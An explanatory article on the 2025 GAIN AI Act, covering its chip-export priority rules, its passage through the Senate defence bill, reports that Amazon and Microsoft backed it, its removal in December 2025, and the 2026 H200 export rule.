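# Amazon's reported support for the GAIN AI Act in 2025

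## What the GAIN AI Act proposed, and how it entered the Senate defence bill

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud unit had privately told US Senate staff that it supported the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers of advanced AI chips priority over buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Microsoft had publicly backed the bill. Nvidia, a main chip supplier to both companies, lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill that December.

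### Chips, licences and the defence bill

The chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors, which carry out the vast numbers of parallel calculations that AI models need. AI developers and the cloud providers that rent computing to them compete especially for chips from Nvidia, the world's largest maker of advanced AI chips, which depends on outside factories to produce its designs. Output cannot grow quickly, because each chip also needs stacks of fast memory, a special base layer and time on an advanced packaging line, which joins the parts into one unit. Chips for Chinese buyers may therefore use the same scarce inputs as chips for American buyers.

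Sending such a chip to China requires an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled product to a given country or buyer. The controls on advanced chips date from October 2022. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) attributes them partly to concern that AI chips could strengthen the military and computing power of US adversaries. By late summer 2025 the controls had loosened. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, noted that the Trump administration had reopened sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, and was considering a China version of the newer Blackwell line. The GAIN AI Act would have added a commercial test to the licence review: whether an American customer was still waiting for the chip.

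The GAIN AI Act's sponsors tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets policy and spending levels for the Defense Department. Congress had passed an NDAA every year for 64 years, according to Lewis-Burke's *Defense Policy Update*, so legislators use it to carry bills that might not pass on their own. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the NDAA, according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs site.

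Whether an amendment gets into the defence bill depends a good deal on the committee chairman. In the Senate, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee gathers the amendments he is willing to accept into a manager's amendment, which he offers as a replacement for the committee's text. Once the Senate adopts it, everything in it becomes part of the Senate's bill, with no separate vote on each item. The House writes its own version, and the two chambers must then agree on a final text in a negotiation called conference, where a provision that only one chamber has passed can easily be dropped.

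### How the provision got in

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the proposal on 2 September 2025 as amendment SA 3714 to S. 2296, the Senate's defence bill. The Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) contains the full text. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, proposed a nearly identical amendment to the House bill, dated the same day (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The House passed its defence bill without that amendment.

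The proposal entered the defence bill through the Senate. On 4 September, Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, proposed his replacement text for the bill, SA 3748. Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported that the text would require makers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American firms before selling to "countries of concern". *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin, located the provision on page 80 of the manager's amendment and reported that the White House adviser David Sacks wanted it removed.

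The Senate passed S. 2296 on 9 October 2025 by 77 votes to 20, but that count is weak evidence of how much support the chip provision had. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2025) shows that senators adopted Wicker's replacement by unanimous consent, and the day's record has no separate vote on the Banks–Warren amendment. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) described the package containing the amendment as one of "noncontroversial" amendments. However, Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the vote a setback for the chip industry's efforts to block the measure.

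Washington Technology reported that the passed provision would require chipmakers selling abroad to fill outstanding US orders and offer foreign buyers no better price. Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*, a law firm's summary, describes a "Certification of Priority" that exporters would submit with a licence application. Both accounts are consistent with the amendment of 2 September. But the Senate modified and amended Wicker's text before adopting it, so the September wording is a good guide to the passed provision but may differ in details such as the response time or the exempt countries.

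### What the texts required

After the Senate vote, the sponsors also introduced the proposal as separate bills, whose text differs from the version in the defence bill. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced H.R. 5885, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on 31 October. Banks and Warren followed on 6 November with S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), joined by the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons.

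| | SA 3714 (2 September) | H.R. 5885 (31 October) | S. 3150 (6 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Exporters to any country outside three lists of exempt countries | Exporters to buyers with a location, headquarters or ultimate parent in a country of concern | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Who must certify | Exporters to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo or to "countries of concern" | Every applicant for the licence above | Every applicant for the licence above |
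| Time for US buyers to respond | At least 15 business days | At least 15 days | At least 15 business days |
| What the notice reveals | Price, quantity and other terms | Left to Commerce Department rules | No duty to reveal customer, price, contract terms or delivery dates |
| Chips not meant for data centres | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Trusted-entity clause | None | Yes | Yes |

Press accounts that gave US buyers 15 days were thus right about the House bill only. Fifteen business days is about three weeks.

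All three texts define the chips by technical thresholds. The main measure is total processing performance, roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip is covered if it scores at least 2,400 with a performance density (performance relative to chip area) of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A chip with a memory speed of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second is covered regardless of its score. The separate bills also cover any chip that scores at least 4,800, whatever its density, along with computers and other products in the same export categories.

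The September amendment opened with a non-binding statement of policy that called on Commerce to refuse licences outright for chips at 4,800 or above, and to hold back weaker chips while Americans were waiting. The later bills omit that statement and treat strong and weak chips the same way.

### Allies, and the clause for trusted companies

Early coverage, including a report in Tom's Hardware, a technology site, said the rule would also put Americans ahead of buyers in allied countries. The bill's supporters had themselves described it imprecisely. In *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, an announcement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described a duty to serve US customers before selling chips "abroad". By 9 September the group was telling Senate leaders, in a letter also signed by Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass, that the act placed no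 restrictions on exports to partners and allies. When the Senate voted in October, MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* used "countries of concern" instead of "abroad".

The denial was right about the queue but too broad about licences. SA 3714 required the certification only for embargoed countries and countries of concern, but it required a licence for every country outside three groups in the export regulations. Exports to a friendly state missing from those groups would therefore have needed a licence. The amendment also had an odd definition of a country of concern: any country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed state. Djibouti, which has a large American base and a Chinese one, could have qualified.

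The separate bills removed most of this doubt with a fixed list of countries. It covers those that US regulations class as arms-embargoed or as embargoed and terrorist-supporting, plus Hong Kong and Macau. The list includes China, Cuba, Syria, North Korea and Iran, according to ExecutiveGov. A buyer in an allied country would face the rule only because of its ownership, so the rule would apply to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany but not to a German company.

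H.R. 5885 and S. 3150 also offer American companies a benefit that has little to do with queueing. A US company that Commerce had approved as trusted could send chips to data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. The destination could not be a country of concern, and the chips would have to stay under the company's ownership and control once in operation. Since the new licence rule applies only to buyers from countries of concern, the clause would have loosened export controls that already existed. (The two bills do not even cite the same ones: the House bill lifts the licences under sections 742.6 and 744.23 of the regulations, the Senate bill those under 742.4 and 744.23.)

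To earn the status, a company would need physical and computer security to prevent chips from being diverted, and an annual audit or attestation. It could not place more than half of its total processing performance outside the United States, and entities from countries of concern could ultimately own no more than 10 percent of it. The Senate bill adds a preference for chips from factories that help revive US manufacturing.

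The timing of the clause bears on why cloud providers liked the bill. It first appeared in H.R. 5885 on 31 October, three weeks after the Senate vote, and is in neither text of 2 September. The September amendment would have given cloud providers a better place in the queue for chips, and H.R. 5885 would also have made it easier for them to equip their own foreign data centres. S. 3150 went further and exempted chips "designed and manufactured exclusively for internal use" from the certification. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all make their own AI chips, though the bill leaves open whether a chip that runs rented computing for customers is in internal use.

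### An order for 10,000 chips

A hypothetical order shows how the certification would work under S. 3150. A company in China wants 10,000 data-centre chips of a kind that Commerce is willing to license, and an American cloud provider wants 4,000 of them.

The seller first posts a public notice that chips otherwise bound for a country of concern are available, and keeps it open for at least 15 business days. The notice need not name the Chinese company or the price. The cloud provider asks for its 4,000 chips on the tenth day. A request for part of the order has the same standing as a request for all of it, so the seller must give the cloud provider priority for those chips. The cloud provider then has 15 business days to take "material steps" towards the purchase. Commerce would define these steps, and a signed purchase order seems likely to qualify. If the cloud provider does nothing, Commerce's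 rules would set out when the seller may proceed without it. If several American companies ask for more than 10,000 chips between them, the seller chooses among them, because the bill gives officials no power to do so.

Suppose the cloud provider signs. That leaves 6,000 chips for China, but the seller still has three statements to make before it can apply for the licence:

- It has no backlog of American orders for this chip, or for a comparable one that relies on a similar production process or supply. A backlog means a documented request, with quantity, price and delivery time, that the seller has not filled or will not fill within normal lead times.
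- It cannot reasonably foresee, from what it knows, that the sale will cause such a backlog, or cut critical production capacity for American buyers, in the following 12 months.
- It is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than it gives Americans.

The backlog statement is the hardest part of the certification to satisfy. Under the right of first refusal, the Chinese buyer loses 4,000 chips. It would lose the other 6,000 as well if a single order from another American customer were overdue, even an order for a different chip from the same packaging line, because Commerce must deny any application that lacks the certification. Commerce could still refuse the licence on security grounds even if the certification were complete.

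### Do chips for China displace American orders?

In their letter supporting the act, Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass argue that making more chips for China must leave fewer for Americans, because chips for both markets draw on the same memory, base layers and packaging lines. As evidence that supply is short, the letter quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said on an earnings call in August 2025, "Everything's sold out." It also cites reports that buyers had booked the Blackwell line about 12 months ahead in late 2024, and forecasts that packaging will remain a bottleneck through 2028.

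That follows if production lines are full, but the letter gives no example of a Chinese order delaying an American one, and its figure for the Blackwell backlog was almost a year old. Selling a chip that was already built for China and is sitting in a warehouse doesn't reduce anyone else's supply. The letter's report that at least $1 billion in smuggled Nvidia chips reached China within three months is good evidence of Chinese demand, but much weaker evidence about American supply.

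Nvidia replied, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, quotes this in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where he calls the shortage a problem that "does not exist". The assurance comes from the seller, which had the most to lose, but it is compatible with Huang's remark, since a company can sell everything it makes and still serve its American customers first. Howell also cites Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, a news summary from Briefly, reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group,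 also opposed the bill, but does not give its reasons.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) offers more telling evidence, because it comes from chip buyers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in late October that the company had been short of space or power for the past few years, not of chips as such. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said a day later that "maybe the bottleneck is power", and that it might move to chips at some point. Both statements sit awkwardly with the companies' reported support for the bill. Brookings discloses that both companies are donors, though the article argues against their reported position. However, the statements describe the experience of two very large companies, while the September amendment referred to small businesses, startups and universities, which have far less influence over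 suppliers.

Supporters replied that if chips are plentiful, Nvidia can fill every American order, sign the certification and ship to China as before. That addresses the complaint about shortage, but the procedure would burden sellers even in a well-supplied market. Brookings argues that a foreign buyer will offer less for a deal that an American buyer can take away at the last minute, and that public notices would give useful information to rival chipmakers. S. 3150 partly addresses the second concern by keeping prices and customers' names private. Brookings also objects that regulators could judge a seller's 12-month forecast in hindsight, and that a backlog might result from a fault at another company's factory. The Senate bill reduces the hindsight problem by tying the forecast to what the seller knew at the time, but it has no exception for a supplier's failure.

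Howell sees the bill as a revival of the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have limited chip exports to most of the world and that the Trump administration rescinded in 2025 before companies had to comply. The comparison overstates the bill's reach, since the priority rule covers about two dozen countries by Brookings' count. His stronger argument is that, in the long run, controls push Chinese customers towards products with no American technology, and Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, can win the sales Nvidia loses in China. Neither he nor Brookings estimates how many sales the certification would prevent. In a real shortage, Nvidia's immediate loss might be small because American buyers would pay for the chips instead, but it would give up its foothold in the Chinese market.

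## The November 2025 reports that Amazon and Microsoft backed the bill

On Thursday 13 November 2025, a week after the senators introduced S. 3150, the Wall Street Journal reported that two of Nvidia's biggest customers supported the bill, which Nvidia was fighting. The article was headlined "Amazon and Microsoft Back Effort That Would Restrict Nvidia's Exports to China". Chip Briefing's *Daily*, a chip-industry newsletter, reprinted several paragraphs, in which the Journal called the disagreement "a rare split" between Nvidia and its customers. The Journal's claim about Amazon was narrower than the headline, because it reported that Microsoft had publicly backed the bill, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit had told Senate staff in private that they supported it.

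The Journal's sources were congressional aides and people familiar with the matter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Did Amazon And Microsoft Just Turn On Nvidia?* (2025). An aide who took part in such a conversation would know what Amazon's officials said. But an aide to one of the bill's sponsors would have had a reason to publicise it, because House and Senate negotiators were then deciding whether to keep the provision in the defence bill. The attribution doesn't show which offices the aides worked for.

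Reuters followed with a summary that other outlets republished. In the first version, which ran as Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025), Amazon had not responded. In a later version, Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, Amazon declined to comment, and Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic still had not replied. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, so its story adds Amazon's response but no second source for Amazon's support. It also does not name the Amazon officials, date their conversations or specify which text they had in mind. Amazon could easily have denied a story that set it against a main supplier, and the fact that it didn't counts slightly in the story's favour, though large companies often decline to comment on their lobbying.

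Some retellings misdescribed the bill that the companies had reportedly endorsed. Asianet Newsable called it the Trump administration's proposed legislation, although senators had written it and David Sacks, the White House adviser, had wanted it out of the defence bill since September. The Journal reported that Trump had taken no position, but that Sacks and other officials had told Senator Banks the policy would have limited impact because the Commerce Department already regulated chip exports. Supporting the bill therefore put Amazon at odds with some of the president's advisers. Reuters described a duty to serve domestic orders before "foreign customers" in general, whereas the Journal, like the bill, limited the duty to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

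### Later reports on Amazon

Six days after the Journal's story, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Amazon and Microsoft had reacted well to changes in the bill, which is weaker than saying they supported it. Axios had four sources for its main news, a White House campaign against the measure, but gave none for the companies' reaction. The article describes that reaction straight after mentioning the licence exemptions for "trusted" entities, which suggests that the late October revision that introduced the exemptions had something to do with the companies' position.

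Bloomberg went further in December, stating as fact and without attribution that Microsoft and Amazon "supported the legislation". The statement is in its report on the bill's defeat, which appeared as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) and again as Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. The article's only unnamed source is a person familiar with the defence bill, whom Bloomberg cites on what that bill contained. Bloomberg has its own reporters covering Congress, and they may well have checked the point, but they could equally have taken it from the Journal, so the report can't count as independent confirmation.

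The government technology news site Nextgov/FCW named Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the bill's supporters that month. It did not mention Amazon, as one would expect if Amazon had never made its support public. None of these reports quotes Amazon confirming, denying or qualifying the Journal's story.

### Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Meta

The evidence on Microsoft is better, because the Journal described its support as public and Microsoft could easily have corrected a false report of its own position. But Reuters, Nextgov/FCW and Bloomberg do not quote the endorsement, name the person who gave it or date it. The date matters because the bill was a rule about who gets chips first until 31 October, and after that it also contained the trusted-entity clause, which would have saved Microsoft a good deal of licensing work abroad.

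The Journal's report that Anthropic supported the bill, like its report about Amazon, relied on unnamed sources, whom it called "the people". Anthropic's actions before and after the report make the claim easy to believe. The company had publicly called for tighter chip controls earlier in 2025, and Nvidia dismissed some of its stories about Chinese smugglers as "tall tales", according to Fortune. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that Senator Warren announced plans for another chip bill with Banks in February 2026 after meeting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2026, Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, because it was trying to block three export-control bills that Anthropic supported, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. This record doesn't prove what Anthropic told senators about the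 GAIN AI Act, but it would be surprising if the company had secretly opposed the bill.

Google and Meta had taken no position, according to the Journal's sources. This is weak evidence that they were neutral, since Amazon had taken no public position either.

### What the cloud providers stood to gain

None of the reports quotes Amazon or Microsoft on its reasons, so any account of their motives is an inference from the bill's text and the companies' businesses.

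The obvious motive is access to chips. Bloomberg observed that the policy would preserve the two companies' access to hardware over Chinese rivals. But the benefit was limited, because every American buyer would have had the same priority, so the bill gave Amazon no advantage over Microsoft or a startup. Executives at both companies had also told investors only weeks earlier that power or space, more than chips, was holding them back. Priority would have served more as protection against a future shortage, at little expense to the two companies, since most of the cost would have fallen on the companies selling chips to China.

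Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives more importance to the trusted-entity clause. In *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, Fedasiuk (2025) writes that "Microsoft and Amazon did not support this bill by accident." He argues that they saw a faster way to equip data centres in places such as Abu Dhabi, Riyadh, Tokyo and Singapore, in return for security measures, audits and ownership limits they already mostly met. Fedasiuk cites nobody at either company, and he wanted the bill to pass. But the timing supports his argument, since the clause appeared two weeks before the Journal's report and Axios linked the companies' approval to changes in the text.

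An industry letter from before the revision also fits his explanation. On 8 September, ITI (2025) told congressional leaders that the GAIN AI Act was "overly broad", would complicate export licensing and would strain the Commerce Department's licensing bureau. ITI represented 80 companies across the industry, including cloud services. The trusted-entity clause addressed part of that complaint by removing whole classes of shipment from the bureau's workload. However, ITI stated in the letter that it wasn't speaking for any one company, so the letter isn't evidence that Amazon or Microsoft disliked the first version and then changed its mind.

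Commercial incentives make Amazon's and Microsoft's support unsurprising, but no one could have predicted from those incentives which companies would support the bill. Google and Meta also run data centres abroad and would have gained from much the same provisions, yet the Journal's sources did not count them as supporters.

### Microsoft's record on export controls

Microsoft's reported support for the bill seems odd at first sight, because the company had spent much of 2025 asking for looser export controls. On 27 February its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration in a post on Microsoft's website to rethink the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip exports to the middle one, which included Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Smith objected that the caps covered "strategically vital markets" and could push those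 countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). Microsoft had a direct interest, because it was developing data centres in the UAE with G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi.

Exports were also on the agenda in July, when Smith spoke at an event that the think tank published as CSIS's *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025). The host asked what would make a compelling American AI offer to the world, especially to poorer countries. (Smith sits on the board of CSIS, which later published Howell's attack on the GAIN AI Act.)

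By 10 November, three days before the Journal's report, Microsoft had a licence to send Nvidia chips to the UAE. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025), Smith said that meeting the cybersecurity and physical-security requirements had made it easier for other American companies to follow.

The UAE case shows how Microsoft would have benefited from the trusted-entity clause. Under the existing system, Microsoft needed the Commerce Department's approval before it could ship chips there, and expanding a data centre could require another application because a licence covers only what its terms allow. As a trusted entity, Microsoft would have gone through the security review once, submitted to an annual audit or attestation, and shipped chips to its own UAE sites without a licence for each delivery. G42 would have gained much less, because it is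 not a US company and could not have qualified, and Microsoft would have had to keep ownership and control of the chips.

Backing the bill is consistent with Microsoft's earlier position. In February Microsoft objected to limits on countries where it was building data centres. The GAIN AI Act put its new limits on China and other countries of concern, where Nvidia would lose the sales, and made it easier to build data centres in the Gulf. There is still some tension in Microsoft's reasoning, because Smith's warning that restricted buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers resembles what Nvidia and its defenders say about buyers in China. Microsoft could answer that its data centres abroad remain American-owned, while chips sold to Chinese companies do not.

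Microsoft was less keen to be tough on China when the measures would have cost it money. In October 2025, Washington Examiner's *Microsoft, politically connected, seeks to alter Chinese investment provision in defense bill* reported that the company had won a concession on a provision about investment in China in the same defence bill. A year later, according to three people cited in AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), Microsoft was among the companies pressing the administration to drop a planned ban on imports of new Chinese optical transceivers, which carry data in AI data centres. There may be good arguments for both positions, but together they make it hard to attribute Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act to a general wish for stricter policy towards China.

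There is less evidence of Amazon's position, but it points the same way. Hours after Smith's post in February, Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, told Bloomberg Television that the company shared the concern about limits on "natural allies of the US", and that America would lose business and relationships to other suppliers under such limits. His remarks are good evidence that Amazon wanted freer exports to friendly countries, but not of its position on sales to China. These reports also don't mention Amazon receiving a licence like Microsoft's for the UAE. Smith included AWS among the companies he expected to expand there, but he was forecasting what a competitor would do.

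### The security case for the bill

The companies may also have thought the bill was good policy, as did many people who did not need chips for data centres. Senator Warren argued in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage of Landmark Bipartisan GAIN* that small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind China's technology giants for the latest chips. The bill would have helped them less than her argument implied, because sellers could still choose among American customers, and a large cloud provider is usually more attractive to them than a startup. But many startups rent their computing from cloud providers, so chips that went to AWS could still have reached them indirectly.

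Fedasiuk makes the national-security case. He writes that many Chinese buyers of American-designed chips work with the Chinese military, and that a lack of computing power is the main obstacle Chinese AI companies complain about. In support of the second point, the Chinese technology company Tencent said on the day of the Journal's report that chip shortages were slowing its cloud business because it was keeping chips for its own AI work, according to a Reuters item that Chip Briefing reprinted. The public and commercial reasons overlap closely here, because a chip shortage leaves Tencent with less computing to rent out and makes it a weaker competitor to American cloud providers.

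Howell fears that controls will push Nvidia's Chinese customers to Huawei, while Fedasiuk replies that each American chip sold in China frees a Huawei chip for sale abroad. Both can be right over different periods. While Huawei can sell everything it makes, extra Nvidia chips in China let it export more. Over several years, however, a protected home market could fund more Chinese production, and ITI's letter cited reports that China was already trying to triple its output of AI chips. Someone worried mainly about the next two years therefore has more reason to support the bill than someone worried about the next ten.

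### The risk of opposing Nvidia

Amazon and Microsoft were among Nvidia's biggest customers, and Nvidia decides which customers get scarce chips first. The bill would not have protected either company if Nvidia was annoyed with it. Nvidia could have given AWS a later delivery date than another American buyer and still signed the certification, as long as it filled the order within normal lead times. An analyst at Futurum Group, a research firm, told the Journal that disputes between Nvidia and the big cloud companies are usually about products and prices, and that the tension was now "getting more complicated".

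None of the reports describes retaliation by Nvidia. Nvidia had publicly rebuked Anthropic, a customer, but punishing Amazon or Microsoft would have cost it far more, because both buy its chips in enormous quantities and design their own, which could replace some of Nvidia's. The risk of retaliation may explain why Amazon's officials spoke only in private. It can't be the whole explanation, since Microsoft also depended on Nvidia and reportedly gave its support in public.

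## How the provision was dropped in December 2025, and what followed in 2026

When the Wall Street Journal published its story on 13 November, House and Senate negotiators were merging their defence bills, and only the Senate's contained the chip provision. The House had passed its bill, H.R. 3838, on 10 September by 231 votes to 196. Moolenaar's amendment may never have reached a vote there. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), the House debated the bill under a structured rule, which lets members offer only the amendments the Rules Committee has selected.

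As in three of the previous four years, the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees negotiated the text informally rather than through a formal conference committee. There was therefore no conference report, which members sign, to show who accepted the result. This makes it hard to establish who removed the chip provision, or on what day.

The negotiators could not easily have kept the provision on their own, because other committees are responsible for export controls. The Senate sent S. 3150 to the Banking Committee, and the House sent H.R. 5885 to Foreign Affairs. By custom, defence negotiators ask the chairs of the responsible committees for consent before including such a measure, and party leaders can also object. They therefore needed approval from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, and from the House Republican leadership.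 David Sacks had been urging senators to drop the provision since September, and by 19 November Axios was reporting a White House campaign against it.

### Huang's visit on 3 December

On 3 December 2025, Jensen Huang met President Trump and then met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. Huang told reporters that he and Trump had discussed export controls, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025). He also told reporters outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office that he was in town to "answer questions about AI".

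Before the Senate meeting, Huang said American companies should have "the best and the most and first", which is close to the principle of the bill Nvidia was fighting. He also argued that Nvidia could not sell degraded chips to China, because buyers there would refuse them.

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called the visit a healthy discussion. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, skipped it because he did not consider Huang an objective source on chip sales to China. The organisers did not invite Democrats. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of the chip provision, complained that Huang wanted to "lobby Republicans in secret" and said he should testify in public.

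Bloomberg reported the same day that the provision was out of the defence bill. The time stamp on Bloomberg Law's version corresponds to 12:50 p.m. in Washington. Bloomberg cited one person familiar with the bill and added that the situation could still change. Two sources told Nextgov/FCW that they also expected the final text to omit the provision, and one of them said, "Maybe GAIN is dead".

### The final law

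The two committees published their agreement on 8 December as a House amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated bill, so that they didn't have to take a new bill through every stage. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported after the release that the GAIN AI Act was not in the text. The House approved the agreement on 10 December by 312 votes to 112, and the Senate accepted it without changes on 17 December by 77 to 20, the same count as in October. Trump signed it the next day, as the White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025) confirms, and it became Public Law 119-60.

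An explanatory statement with the same standing as one from a formal conference accompanied the agreement in the Congressional Record of 10 December. Such statements usually note which chamber proposed a measure and whether the agreement keeps it, but they seldom give the political reason for leaving something out. Explanations for the provision's defeat therefore rely on press reports and participants' accounts.

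Several other measures aimed at Chinese technology did become law. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as possibly the most significant. The act restricts American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI and semiconductors, with links to China and other countries of concern. It authorises $150 million a year for two years to run the programme. Other sections of the NDAA bar the Defense Department from using AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ban the company's app from intelligence agencies' national security systems. From 2028, the NDAA phases in limits on the department's purchases of batteries with Chinese components or technology. Kraus calls the Trump administration's efforts to approve chip sales to China a notable exception to this trend.

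### Explaining the defeat

Bloomberg called the outcome "a massive lobbying win" for Nvidia. The company had campaigned against the provision, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had gone in person to the president and to the committee with jurisdiction. Jim Banks, the provision's Republican sponsor, also blamed Nvidia's lobbyists when he questioned Huang at a Senate hearing a year later.

The order of events doesn't show that Huang's visit decided the matter. Brown gives no times for the meetings, so some may have happened after Bloomberg's source knew the provision had been dropped. Even the meeting with Trump, earlier in the day, would have left very little time for a change of plan. Nvidia had also been lobbying for months before the visit, and that may have mattered more.

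White House opposition is better supported as the immediate cause. It began in September and had become an organised campaign two weeks before the provision was dropped. The provision needed the consent of Republicans, who had reason to listen to a Republican president. In early December the White House was also deciding whether to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip that Bloomberg, in the report Transport Topics carried, described as better than anything China makes. Writing a priority rule into law would have made those sales harder to approve.

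The two explanations overlap. Bloomberg wrote that the White House "sided with Nvidia", and Huang could put his case to Trump directly. If Nvidia persuaded the White House, the defeat was a lobbying win, even if the White House's efforts in Congress were decisive. But Sacks had repeatedly argued that selling more chips to China would strengthen American technological leadership, so he would have needed little persuading. The public evidence doesn't show how much Nvidia changed anyone's mind.

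The provision was easy to remove because it had no House counterpart, so the House negotiators had no text of their own to defend. But that can't be the whole explanation. According to Nextgov/FCW, the FIGHT China Act, a proposal to restrict investment in Chinese technology, was also in the Senate's defence bill but not the House's. The final law still restricted such investment, through the COINS Act.

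That comparison also weakens the argument about committee jurisdiction, because the Senate Banking Committee handles outbound investment too. One difference is that the Trump administration had left Biden-era Treasury rules on outbound investment in force but was fighting the chip provision.

Scott's role in 2025 is uncertain. As chairman he could probably have blocked the provision, but that doesn't mean he did.

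### The H200 decision and the January rule

On 8 December, the day the committees published the defence bill, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In August the administration had made a similar deal for weaker chips from Nvidia and AMD, with the government taking 15 percent.

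The GAIN AI Act would have covered the H200. The chip scores about 15,800 on the bill's main measure of processing performance, more than three times the 4,800 at which the September amendment urged Commerce to refuse licences outright. The binding part of the bill might also have stopped the sales, because Nvidia would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, only months after Huang had said everything was sold out.

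The Commerce Department put Trump's decision into effect on 15 January 2026. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) describes the change as a move from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China and Macau. Exporters must pay a 25 percent tariff, have an outside laboratory test the chips, and check who their customers are. The tariff, a tax on imports, can apply because the chips are made abroad and pass through the United States for testing on their way to China.

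The policy also contains a version of the idea that the White House had opposed in Congress. It caps a seller's shipments to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers. The Commerce Department's rule also requires the seller to certify that U.S. supply is sufficient and that production for China will not take factory capacity from American users. These conditions address the same concern as the GAIN AI Act, but unlike the Act, they do not give American buyers notice of a planned sale or let them claim the chips for themselves. Commerce can also change the rule without congressional approval.

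| | GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) | January 2026 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | No action since its introduction | In force | Leaders have agreed to add it to the next defence bill |
| Effect on sales to China | Allowed with a licence, once the seller certifies that Americans come first | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and MI325X | No Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months |
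| Protection for American buyers | Right of first refusal and no backlog of orders | Cap on China's share and a certification of US supply | No priority right reported |
| Role for Congress | None in individual sales | None in individual sales | 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |

The loosening did not lead to lasting sales of H200s. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Faisal also reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced products. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026,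 while Huawei's would reach about half.

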